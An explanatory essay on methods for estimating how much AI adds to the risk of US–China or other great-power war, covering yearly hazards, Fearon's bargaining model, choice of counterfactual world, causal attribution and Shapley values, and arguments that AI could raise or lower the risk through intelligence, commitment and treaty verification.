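# Methods for estimating how much AI adds to the risk of great-power war

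## What does it mean to say that AI adds to the risk of great-power war?

Great-power war is direct armed conflict between two or more of the world's most powerful states. The most recent one on the standard historical list is the Korean War of 1950–53, in which Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops. Today analysts worry most about the United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Some argue that AI makes war between them more likely.

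To say that AI adds to the risk of great-power war is to say that war is more likely over some period in a world with AI than in a comparison world, or counterfactual, where AI is absent or weaker. AI's marginal contribution is the difference between the two probabilities, which can change a good deal with the choice of counterfactual. Nobody can observe either probability, because history runs only once and great-power wars are few. Estimates therefore rely on the historical record, forecasters' judgement and theories of why states fight.

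### What counts as a great-power war

The political scientist Jack Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, counts a war as a great-power war when at least one great power fights on each side and battle deaths average 1,000 a year. He defines a great power as a state that has high military capability relative to others, can project force beyond its borders, and is treated as a great power by other states. Stephen Clare, in *Great power conflict*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names the United States, China, Russia and India as the present-day great powers. He sets the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with at least one of the four on each side.

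The estimated probability of a great-power war depends on what counts as one. If any deadly clash counts, one has already happened this decade, when Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020–21. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public site that pools predictions, also vary with the definition. *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) is about a full war, which by 80,000 Hours' account means at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year. The pooled forecast was 15% in November 2025. A month earlier, the forecast was 49% for a US–China conflict that kills at least 100 people before 2050, a related question listed beside Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025).

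Part of that gap comes from the longer period. A commenter on the essay *War between the US and China* explained the rest. War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most conflicts stay small and a few become enormous, so much of the probability falls between 100 deaths and the 25,000 that the essay assumed for a short, limited war. At the high end, one member of the forecasting team Samotsvety (2024) guessed that a US–China or Russia–NATO war would have maybe a 50% chance of killing ten million people or more. Clare also reports two Metaculus forecasts from March 2023 that use very high thresholds. They gave a 20% chance of a world war with more than ten million deaths before 2050 and an 11% chance of a global thermonuclear war by 2070.

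Some survey figures that look like probabilities of war are shares of respondents. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), a survey of strategists by an American think tank, found that 40 percent expected a world war by 2035, meaning a multifront conflict among great powers. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) found the same share. If strategists said yes only to things they thought more likely than not, a rise in every strategist's estimate from 45 to 55 percent would move the share from zero to 100 percent.

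### Yearly hazard and cumulative probability

Forecasts that end in 2035, 2050 and 2070 need a common unit. The usual one is the hazard: the probability that war begins in a given year if it has not begun before. If the hazard h stays the same every year, the probability of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The formula multiplies the yearly chances of peace. A 2% hazard leaves a 98% chance of peace each year, and 0.98 to the power of 10 is about 0.82, so the ten-year risk is about 18%. Adding up the yearly hazards gives 20%, which is close enough over a decade, but over 77 years it gives 154%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

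Running the formula backwards turns each forecast into the constant hazard that would produce it:

| Event | Forecast | Implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| US–China conflict with at least 100 deaths, before 2050 | 49% (Metaculus, October 2025) | 2.7% |
| US–China war, before 2035 | 15% (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, November 2025) | 1.8% |
| War between any of the US, China, Russia and India, before 2050 | 30% (Clare's own, in 80,000 Hours) | 1.3% |
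| World war with over ten million deaths, before 2050 | 20% (Metaculus in 2023, via 80,000 Hours) | 0.8% |
| Global thermonuclear war, by 2070 | 11% (Metaculus in 2023, via 80,000 Hours) | 0.25% |

The hazard falls by a factor of about eleven from the top row to the bottom, mostly because the rows define the event differently. The rows are not fully consistent. The second, which covers only a war between the United States and China, has a higher hazard than the third, which would count that war and others. Different people made these forecasts at different times.

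The hazard can also rise while the overall probability falls. In June 2023 an aggregated forecast put the chance of a US–China war before 2035 at 17%, and by November 2025 the Metaculus figure was 15%. But the later forecast covered about two and a half fewer years, so the implied annual hazard rose slightly, from 1.6% to 1.8%.

The worked examples from here on use a baseline risk (the probability of war before any adjustment for AI) of 0.5% a year, which comes to 4.9% over ten years and 22% over fifty. This figure is meant to make the arithmetic easy to follow and is not a forecast. It is lower than most of the hazards in the table.

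### What history suggests about the baseline

Clare starts from the past five centuries, which saw about two great-power wars per century. Naively extrapolated, that rate implies a 2% chance of such a war each year and an 80% chance of at least one by 2100.

This rate counts only what Levy calls general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill at least 1,000 soldiers per million of population. Levy's fuller list for 1495 to 1975, reprinted in Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3*, has 64 wars with great powers on both sides, or about 13 a century. Levy's data therefore supports a base rate of two or about 13 wars a century, depending on which wars are counted. Clare's own forecast covers any war with 1,000 battle deaths in a year, which is closer to the fuller list.

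These rates may not still hold. The wars on the long list become less frequent over time, with only nine of the 64 beginning after 1815, or fewer than six a century. Goldstein finds only three years without a great-power war between 1511 and 1606, but by the nineteenth century peace had become the normal condition. The wars that interrupted it were shorter, though those that began in 1914 and 1939 were far deadlier.

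Clare lists four reasons to think the risk has dropped since 1945. Nuclear weapons make war between the states that have them ruinous, trade makes war more economically damaging, international institutions give states a place to negotiate, and democracies almost never fight each other. The last reason doesn't apply to a war between the United States and China, since China is not a democracy.

He weighs this against the close calls of the Cold War. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Soviet fighters scrambled to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The U-2 pilot noticed his error in time. He also points out that eighty years of peace is weaker evidence than it seems. If the risk of war had been a constant 2% a year, there would still have been a 20% chance of getting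 through those eighty years without one.

Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the hazard fell to 0.4% a year after 1945. Eighty years of peace would then have been 73% likely, against 20% under the old rate, so the long peace favours the lower hazard by a factor of between three and four. An observer who began 65% confident in the old rate and 35% in the new one would by now have roughly swapped those weights. Averaging the two hypotheses with the new weights gives a 45% chance of war over the next 77 years, the same figure Clare reports from a calculation of this kind. The hazard for the first year is just under 1%, about twice the illustrative baseline. Reasonable people could defend half or double that hazard, even before accounting for AI.

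### Three ways to state an effect

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI raises the yearly hazard of war from 0.5% to 0.75%. The probability of war over ten years then rises from 4.9% to 7.3%. There are three common ways to report this increase.

The difference in probability is 2.4 percentage points. The ratio is about 1.5, so war has become about 50% more likely. The share of the risk attributable to AI is the difference divided by the new total, 2.4 out of 7.3, or about a third.

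If war would come in 49 of a thousand possible decades without AI and in 73 with it, then AI raises the chance of war this decade by 2.4 percentage points and is responsible for about a third of the risk. Both figures describe the same estimate, but the second probably sounds more alarming, even though more than nine hundred of the decades stay peaceful either way. The difference in percentage points is usually more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it shows how many wars would be avoided if AI's effect were removed. The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it, here about 1.5, is easier to apply to another baseline, provided that AI's effect scales with the baseline.

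The attributable share is the easiest of the three to misread. It does not mean that historians could pick out which 24 of the 73 wars AI caused. Shares for different causes need not add up to 100%. If a war would need both a crisis over Taiwan and a panic about AI, removing either one would prevent it, so the whole war counts toward both shares.

A forecast for a world with AI is not, by itself, any of these three things. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance that a third world war would happen within five years after the arrival of human-level AI. Without a forecast for the same five years in a world where AI stalls, we can't tell whether AI has a large effect on that chance or none.

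### Why states fight

To say how AI would change the hazard, we need an account of what causes it. The most influential is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon starts from the premise that war destroys things both sides value. Both would therefore do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in, and he asks why they don't.

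Fearon's example has two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range widens as war becomes more costly. An explanation of war between rational states has to show why they don't settle within that range.

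Private information is one obstacle to a settlement. If each party in the example is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. They could tell each other what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, so neither can believe the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's forces were better than Russian leaders believed. According to Fearon, Japan could not just announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

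The second obstacle is the commitment problem: a state cannot bind itself not to exploit power it will hold later. Fearon builds a model in which A is growing stronger and B must decide whether to fight now. Some invented numbers show how it works. Say the whole stake is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 90% of the one before, so that holding all of it for ever is worth 10. B has an even chance of winning today, at a cost of 1, so war is worth 4 to B. The most that A can offer this year is everything, worth 1. From next year A will demand as much as B will put up with. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 80%, B's share of that later peace is worth only 0.9, which makes 1.9 in all, and B attacks. With these numbers, any rise beyond about 57% is enough. Fearon's general condition for an attack is

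δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the weight on the following period (0.9 here).

In this model, B fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once A has grown stronger, rather than an attack, and neither side is greedy, mistaken or misinformed. But if the loss from war in the example rose to 4.5, as it might with nuclear weapons, fighting would be worth only 0.5 to B. A could concede more than that this year, so B would never attack, however steep its decline. Fearon thinks that German leaders' dread of growing Russian power in 1914 made them readier to risk war, but he doubts that it produced the war by itself.

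Fearon's third possible explanation for war is that some issues can't be divided, such as which prince gets a throne. He finds this the least convincing of the three, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems.

Fearon sets aside two other causes of war, while granting that they matter in practice. The first is that leaders make errors, such as misjudging an opponent or neglecting the losses a war will bring. The second is that leaders' interests can differ from their state's, because a ruler may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Any estimate of AI's effect has to allow for both, and the second is easy to forget when writing about "China" or "the United States" as if each were a single person.

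Fearon's conditions can't be used to predict which crisis will end in war. Rival states nearly always have secrets and can never fully commit to keeping their promises, yet they are mostly at peace. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) concludes that the conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war follows is close to random. If he is right, the answer should be a probability, because even a perfect analyst could not do much better.

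### What AI might change

Much of the argument concerns AI that does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in all strategically important fields. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In principle, that transition could take months or decades. A state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that rivals can no longer prevent it from getting what it wants.

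These terms fit fairly easily into Fearon's model. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage expects p₂ to come close to 1, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to negotiate before that happens. Clare suggests that AI might speed up a rival's economy, strengthen its armed forces or even let it track and disable an opponent's nuclear arsenal, and that a government that sees this coming may feel pressed to strike first. He thinks this outcome is far from certain, since states could cooperate on AI.

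AI could help bring about a war in several ways. In a preventive war, a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In a pre-emptive war, a state that believes it is about to be attacked strikes first to gain the advantage. In inadvertent escalation, a state's actions lead to a war it did not intend or expect, as might have happened over the stray U-2. Clare expects that the next great-power war, if there is one, is more likely to result from a leader's decision than from an accident. The distinction matters for estimation because the risk of preventive war depends on what governments believe about future AI, while the risk of inadvertent escalation depends on the systems that armed forces put into service.

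Analysts can quantify the added risk in several ways. The simplest is to multiply a baseline hazard by a factor for AI. Another is to identify the conditions under which a government would gain by attacking before its rival reaches AGI, and estimate how likely they are. Analysts can also break the path to war into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities. Some model leaders' beliefs about AGI, since leaders act on those beliefs whether or not they are correct. Others let the estimate vary with the date AGI arrives and the speed of takeoff. For inadvertent war, modellers estimate how often crises occur and how often military AI would cause one to escalate into fighting. Analysts can also estimate the risks of deliberate and inadvertent war separately, then combine them without counting any war twice. Game theory, wargames and simulations can test the assumptions behind these methods.

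## Compared with what world is AI's effect measured?

Analysts who write about "the risk due to AI" rarely specify which world they are comparing against, which leaves the size of that risk undefined.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they attribute deaths to obesity. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that such figures mean little unless one specifies the intervention that would remove the cause. Persuading people to eat less and exercise more would affect death rates differently from mass liposuction, and a catastrophe that left everyone thinner would probably raise them.

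The risk of war in the comparison world depends on why that world lacks AI. If governments had agreed by treaty not to build it, the United States and China would get along better, and war would be less likely for reasons that have little to do with AI. If technical obstacles had stopped AI's development, relations between the two countries would be much as they were. If a war had destroyed the Taiwanese factories that make the most advanced chips, the comparison world would already include the great-power war whose risk is being estimated.

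Some epidemiologists think Levine's demand goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that conditions such as obesity would no longer count as causes, and that researchers would study only interventions. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* replies that an intervention must be clearly described but need not be feasible. That standard seems reasonable for AI too, since an analyst can describe the world without AI even though nobody can uninvent it.

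### Five comparison worlds

The table builds on the earlier example of a 0.75% yearly hazard with AI, or 7.3% over ten years. All the hazards are invented, and some of the true effects could be negative.

| Comparison world | What counts as AI's effect | Yearly hazard there | AI's contribution over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never developed | Everything AI has changed or will change | 0.50% | 2.4 points |
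| AI frozen at its 2026 level | Future progress only | 0.60% | 1.4 points |
| Slower progress | The speed of progress | 0.65% | 0.9 points |
| AI without military use | Targeting, surveillance, autonomous weapons | 0.70% | 0.5 points |
| AI without a US–China race | The rivalry over AI | 0.55% | 1.9 points |

The largest contribution is about five times the smallest, although the actual world is the same in every row. The effects overlap, so adding them up would make no sense.

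One possible comparison is with a world where AI was never developed, which is probably what most people take "the risk due to AI" to mean. It is also the hardest comparison to estimate, because someone has to decide when that world's history diverged from ours. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) points out that "removing" a risk factor in this kind of calculation means imagining a population that never had it. For AI, that would mean imagining different decades of computing and a very different modern economy. The best available evidence is the record of wars before AI, but for most of that period China was much weaker and nobody had nuclear weapons. Forecasts don't settle the matter either. The hazard of a US–China war that they imply rose slightly between 2023 and 2025 while AI improved enormously, but so much else happened in those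 years that AI might account for all of the rise or none of it.

One possible baseline is a world where **AI stays at its 2026 level**. Armed forces keep the systems they have and chip controls stay in place, so only further progress counts as AI's effect. The Global Burden of Disease project's *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* similarly separates "attributable burden", the disease that people would not have today if their past exposure had been different, from "avoidable burden", the future disease that a change from now on could prevent. A government choosing a policy in late 2026 needs an estimate of avoidable risk.

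A forecasting site could ask for the probability of war if AI progress stops next year, but it could score the answers only if progress did stop. The answers might also mislead, because one likely reason for a sudden stop is a blockade of Taiwan, and a sensible forecaster might therefore give a higher probability of war if AI progress stops. The analyst also has to specify whether governments know about the stop. If Beijing still expects an American AGI in 2030, it keeps its motive for a preventive war.

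A world with slower AI progress is a useful comparison for policy because governments could perhaps bring it about. The comparison has to specify how much slower, such as AGI arriving five years later than it otherwise would. Epidemiologists can often find a real population to compare with. For example, *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study in Nigeria, uses a scheme by Murray and Lopez in which a "feasible" minimum is a level of risk exposure that some population has already reached. We can't observe a world with slower AI, so any estimate has to come from a theory of how the pace of progress affects governments.

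A world in which AI exists but armed forces don't use it may be the easiest comparison to model, because researchers can study the same crisis with and without a particular system. But military use is hard to define, because a ban would have to cover general-purpose products that armed forces also use. A rival would also have to believe that the ban was working.

In a world with **AI but no US–China race**, both countries have AI, but neither is trying to get ahead of the other. Hostility is both a cause and a result of the race. If there is no race because Washington and Beijing trust each other, they are also less likely to fight over Taiwan, and the comparison attributes all their hostility to AI. A better comparison would keep the two countries hostile but give both the same AI at the same time. Asking experts to guess is probably the only way to estimate the risk of war in that world.

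### Why current forecasts already contain AI

A forecast made today describes the actual world, where AI matters for war in at least two ways, one of them economic. 80,000 Hours cites American export controls on advanced AI chips as evidence of tension between the United States and China, and notes that both countries value Taiwan's technology industries. Anyone who estimates the chance of a war over Taiwan with these facts in mind has partly allowed for AI, whether or not they mention it.

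AI is also part of how armed forces fight. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, worked inside Maven as an extra layer of reasoning. The American commander in the region said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven.

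This shows that a forecast of war between the United States and China now concerns at least one military that relies on AI. It doesn't show that AI made the war with Iran more likely, and Iran is not a great power. Forecasters can also see how the war has gone. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". A government that makes the same mistake about Taiwan might be readier to attack, while one that has learned from Iran might be more cautious, and a careful forecaster has already considered which is more likely.

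Multiplying a forecast that already reflects AI by a factor for AI counts AI twice. Clare's 30% chance of a great-power war before 2050, for example, partly reflects his concern about AI. Suppose that AI raises the yearly hazard by half, a figure invented for this example, and that his forecast fully allows for it. Without AI, the forecast would have been about 21%, so AI adds about nine percentage points. An analyst who mistakes the 30% for an AI-free baseline and raises the hazard by half again gets about 41%.

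A forecast may account for only some of AI's effect. A forecaster might have thought hard about chips and targeting software but hardly at all about superintelligence. Some upward adjustment could then be right, but outsiders can't tell how much. Forecasters could help by publishing a second forecast for a specified world with less AI.

A historical base rate reflects almost no AI, so multiplying it by an estimate of AI's effect doesn't count AI twice, but it also leaves out everything else that is new. Clare's calculation from past wars gives a 22% chance of great-power war before 2050, while his overall forecast is 30%. The eight-point gap can't all be attributed to AI, because the overall forecast also reflects worsening relations between the great powers and includes smaller wars that the calculation excludes.

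### A war over Taiwan in 2029

Suppose China invades Taiwan in 2029 and the United States defends the island. China's leaders had several reasons to invade. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which leans towards independence, had won the 2028 election. China's armed forces had recovered from a long anti-corruption campaign. The leaders also feared that the United States would soon build AGI, using Taiwanese chips that China could not buy.

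The story is invented, but its ordinary politics are realistic. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because Beijing hopes for a better result in Taiwan's 2028 election and partly because the anti-corruption campaign has set back China's forces. China may consider force after 2028 if the DPP wins again, so a Taiwan war in 2029 would have plausible causes even if AI did not exist.

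The usual way to judge whether AI caused this war is the but-for test, which is whether the war would have happened without the fear of falling behind in AI if everything else had stayed the same. If China's leaders had already decided to invade if the DPP won, the war would have happened anyway and AI did not cause it. If they were divided and the fear led them to invade, the war would not have happened without that fear, so AI passes the test. The election may also pass, since the leaders might have waited if the DPP had lost.

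The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient on their own. If the election result and the fear about AI would each have been enough to cause an invasion, removing just one would not have prevented it. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither caused the invasion.

A contributory-cause test deals with this case. Under this test, the fear counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were all actually present and together were enough to bring about the war. The fear and the recovered armed forces make up such a set, which would not have been enough without the fear. By the same reasoning, the election also counts as a cause. However, so do many other conditions, including the existence of ships, and the test does not measure how much each cause mattered.

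The contributory test identifies the wars in which AI plays a part. AI's marginal contribution to risk depends on the wars that would not have happened without it, minus any that it prevents. Historians of the 2029 war might find AI mentioned throughout the Chinese records and still conclude that the war would have happened without it. Levine describes a similar distinction in epidemiology between "etiologic" cases, which a factor helped to cause, and "excess" cases, which would not have occurred without it. Levine also notes that the usual attributable fraction can greatly understate the proportion of etiologic cases.

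### Dividing the risk between causes

Suppose that, seen from today, the probability of a Taiwan war in 2029 depends on two things, with these invented values:

| | No fear about AI | Fear about AI |
|---|---|---|
| DPP loses | 1% | 2% |
| DPP wins | 3% | 10% |

If the DPP wins and China's leaders fear falling behind, the risk is 10%. Removing the fear would lower it to 3%, so AI accounts for seven of the ten points, or 70% of the risk. Removing the DPP's victory would lower it to 2%, so the election accounts for 80%. The two shares add up to 150% because both include the extra risk that arises only when the two causes are present together.

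Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoid counting the combined effect twice. They average a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. If the fear comes first, it raises the risk from 1% to 2%, which is one percentage point. If it comes after the election, it raises the risk from 3% to 10%, which is seven points, so its average effect is four points. The election adds two points if it comes first and eight if it comes second, for an average of five. These two averages and the one point of risk present without either cause add up to the full 10%.

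Ferguson and colleagues use this kind of averaging to divide the risk of stroke among ten factors, including smoking, diet and high blood pressure. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so they sample orders at random. They also warn that removing one factor can change others. For example, a better diet lowers blood pressure. Fear about AI affects other causes of war in the same way. Without it, Washington might never have restricted chip exports, and Taiwan would matter less to both the United States and China.

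One drawback of Shapley values here is that they depend on how the analyst lists the causes. When a war requires every cause on the list, each gets an equal share, so AI's share drops from a half to a third if the analyst splits "politics" into "the election" and "military readiness". Another drawback is that they don't measure what a government would gain by acting. Once the DPP has won, removing the fear about AI cuts the risk by seven points, regardless of AI's Shapley value.

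Another option is to give the combined effect its own share. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* calculates separate weights for different groups of causes acting together, and the weights add up to 100%. In the simplest version, the ten points would be split into one for the background, one for the fear alone, two for the election alone and six for the two together. This is probably the most informative of the three answers, though "mostly the combination" is harder to put in a headline.

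### AI as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a measure that doesn't require dividing the risk. The book is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry, defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe. Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing the risk when the factor is at its actual level with the risk when it is at its lowest level. His leading example is great-power war. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be more than a percentage point.

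The same measure works one step earlier, with great-power war as the outcome and AI as the factor:

AI's contribution = P(war | AI at its actual level) − P(war | AI at its lowest level).

Both levels in the formula need a definition. If the lowest level is no AI at all, the invented figures in the table of comparison worlds give 2.4 points. If it is the least AI that governments could still bring about, the world frozen at 2026 is a better comparison, and it gives 1.4 points. The actual level is also hard to define, because a forecast to 2050 requires a whole path of AI progress, and nobody knows what that path will be.

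AI also varies in more than one way that could affect the risk of war. The risk might depend less on how capable AI is than on how far one country is ahead, or on what its armed forces use AI for. Two equally advanced rivals could be safer than two less advanced ones with a wide gap between them. The lowest level of AI need not be the safest, so an analyst who uses Ord's measure should say which feature of AI they imagine reducing.

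### Wars added and wars brought forward

AI might cause a war in 2029 that would otherwise have come in 2034. Whether that counts as an extra war depends on when the forecast period ends. AI adds a war if the period ends in 2030, but not if it ends in 2040, because there would be one war by then either way.

*Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* builds the cut-off into its definition by comparing the probability of disease before a given age with and without the risk factor. The choice of age makes little difference in its examples, but for war the choice of cut-off can make a large difference. For example, AI could change the illustrative baseline hazard of 0.5% a year in two ways. It could permanently raise the hazard by half. Or it could only make wars come sooner, by up to five years, so that fifteen years' worth of risk falls within the first ten and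 the hazard then returns to normal.

| | War within 10 years | War within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.9% | 22% |
| AI brings wars forward by up to five years | 7.2% | 24% |
| AI raises the hazard by half permanently | 7.3% | 31% |

After ten years, a permanent rise in risk looks almost identical to a change in timing, so researchers can't distinguish the two with a ten-year forecast, however good it is. After fifty years, the permanent rise has added nine percentage points to the risk, and the change in timing has added only two.

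A constant hazard, taken literally, makes war certain eventually, so even the permanent rise only brings wars forward. Over an unlimited period, AI adds a war only if the danger would otherwise have passed. The danger over Taiwan might pass because of a political settlement, or because a later Chinese leadership cared less about the island. An analyst who thinks such an outcome likely should count most of the wars that AI brings forward as extra wars, since a few more years of peace might have been enough to avoid them.

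Timing could also change how deadly a war would be. 80,000 Hours expects China's nuclear arsenal to grow, so a war in 2029 might involve fewer warheads than the same war in 2034.

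## Could AI lower the risk of war as well as raise it?

AI would lower the risk of war if it prevented more wars than it caused. There are serious arguments both that AI would worsen each of the main causes of war and that it would ease each of them. These causes are private information, commitment problems, leaders' errors and small losses from fighting.

### Private information

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. Both can accept a peaceful split as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%. If each side puts its chances at 75%, each expects $55 from fighting, and the $110 total is more than there is to divide. If better intelligence lowers each estimate to 65%, each expects only $45 and they can settle.

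AI could bring such estimates closer together by helping governments watch each other's forces and predict how those forces would perform. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke studied an older technology, reconnaissance satellites, and found in 2021 that states with them are significantly less likely to get into disputes that kill many people. This only weakly supports the argument about AI, because the few states that own such satellites are unusual in other ways. States can also respond to surveillance by becoming harder to assess. In a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states that begin with no military secrets may choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably.

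A forum analysis of AI prediction services uses both findings and concludes that the effect depends on whether the opponents are great or small powers. It assumes that a great power would gain a lot of predictive ability and a small power very little. This mechanism alone would make war between a great power and a small one less likely, but would hardly change the risk of war between two great powers. The first result is shaky because, according to the analysis, small powers would probably also be worse at making their behaviour unpredictable, which would make them easier to attack.

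AI also gives governments something new to be uncertain about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could disagree about which of them is stronger. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that AI might both expose old secrets and create new ones. AI in a small data centre could be used to uncover what a rival wants to hide, while outsiders would find it nearly impossible to see what had been discovered. Governments might then know more about each other's submarines but less about each other's AI, which would make it harder to judge who would win a war if the outcome increasingly depended on AI.

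*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on whether faster AI progress would lower the risk of war. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI, while nobody can tell how far along anyone else is, and that fast, visible progress would end this uncertainty sooner. She compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

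Her argument holds only if rivals can see each other's AI progress. She assumes they can see test results, computing power and similar signs, even if they can't see the code. She also concedes that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy, in which case her argument would no longer hold. Researchers could test this by comparing what each government believed about its rival's AI before a major release with what the system could do. If those estimates become more accurate over time, the uncertainty is shrinking.

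### Commitment

A state has reason to keep a promise if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose that a state caught cheating on an agreement loses 0.2 a year forever, starting next year, and that each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. The total punishment is worth 1.8 today. If its rival has an even chance of catching it, the expected punishment is 0.9, enough to deter any cheating that gains less than that. Raising the chance of detection to 90% raises the expected punishment to about 1.6. But if cheating gives the state such a lead that its rival can impose a loss of only 0.05 a year, the expected punishment falls to about 0.4, even with a 90% chance of detection.

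These numbers are invented, but AI could both lower and raise the risk of war. It might make cheating on agreements easier to catch, but it might also let one state get so far ahead that no other state could punish it. For that reason, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats commitment problems as the more important of its two reasons to fear a pre-emptive war before superintelligence.

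*Freeing Thucydides*, a forum essay, makes the most ambitious argument that AI could promote peace. People can rely on contracts because the state punishes anyone who breaks them, but rival great powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted. The essay suggests that AI could become one if states gave it control of weapons and could be confident it would follow agreed rules indefinitely. The rivals could build that confidence by having their own AI systems jointly train the enforcer, or by sharing custody of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

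The essay concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal how it will act, and that every method of verification must itself be verified. It argues that an imperfectly safe agreement is acceptable if it is better than the alternative, which may be war. A commenter objects that higher stakes could make governments too frightened of losing to negotiate, and that the essay should explain why AI would improve coordination faster than it raises this danger. The objection seems right, since the essay itself accepts that one state could gain a decisive advantage while the others are still learning to trust such a system.

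More modest proposals would have states check each other's AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but they could probably evade the hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

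AI is hard to inspect. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and the research needs relatively few chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance what harm an AI system could do.

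The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare largely because the access needed to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI and concludes that a general agreement on military AI is unlikely. It considers limits on superintelligence more achievable, since states could keep the data centres that train it separate from those that run military systems. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that a trusted AI inspector could report key facts without revealing much else, but adds that the world is a long way from trusting AI to settle or enforce treaties.

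The leading state might be able to reassure its rivals without a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. This would be hard if rivals were very confident that it would gain such an advantage and use it against them. But if they were unsure, which the paper treats as more realistic, even partial reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. A useful test of all these ideas would be a trial in which one team tries to hide a large training run and another tries to find it with the proposed tools.

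### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons mostly determine whether any lead could be too large to punish. Fearon argues in his essay for the RAND collection that AGI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. It could do so only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence against them.

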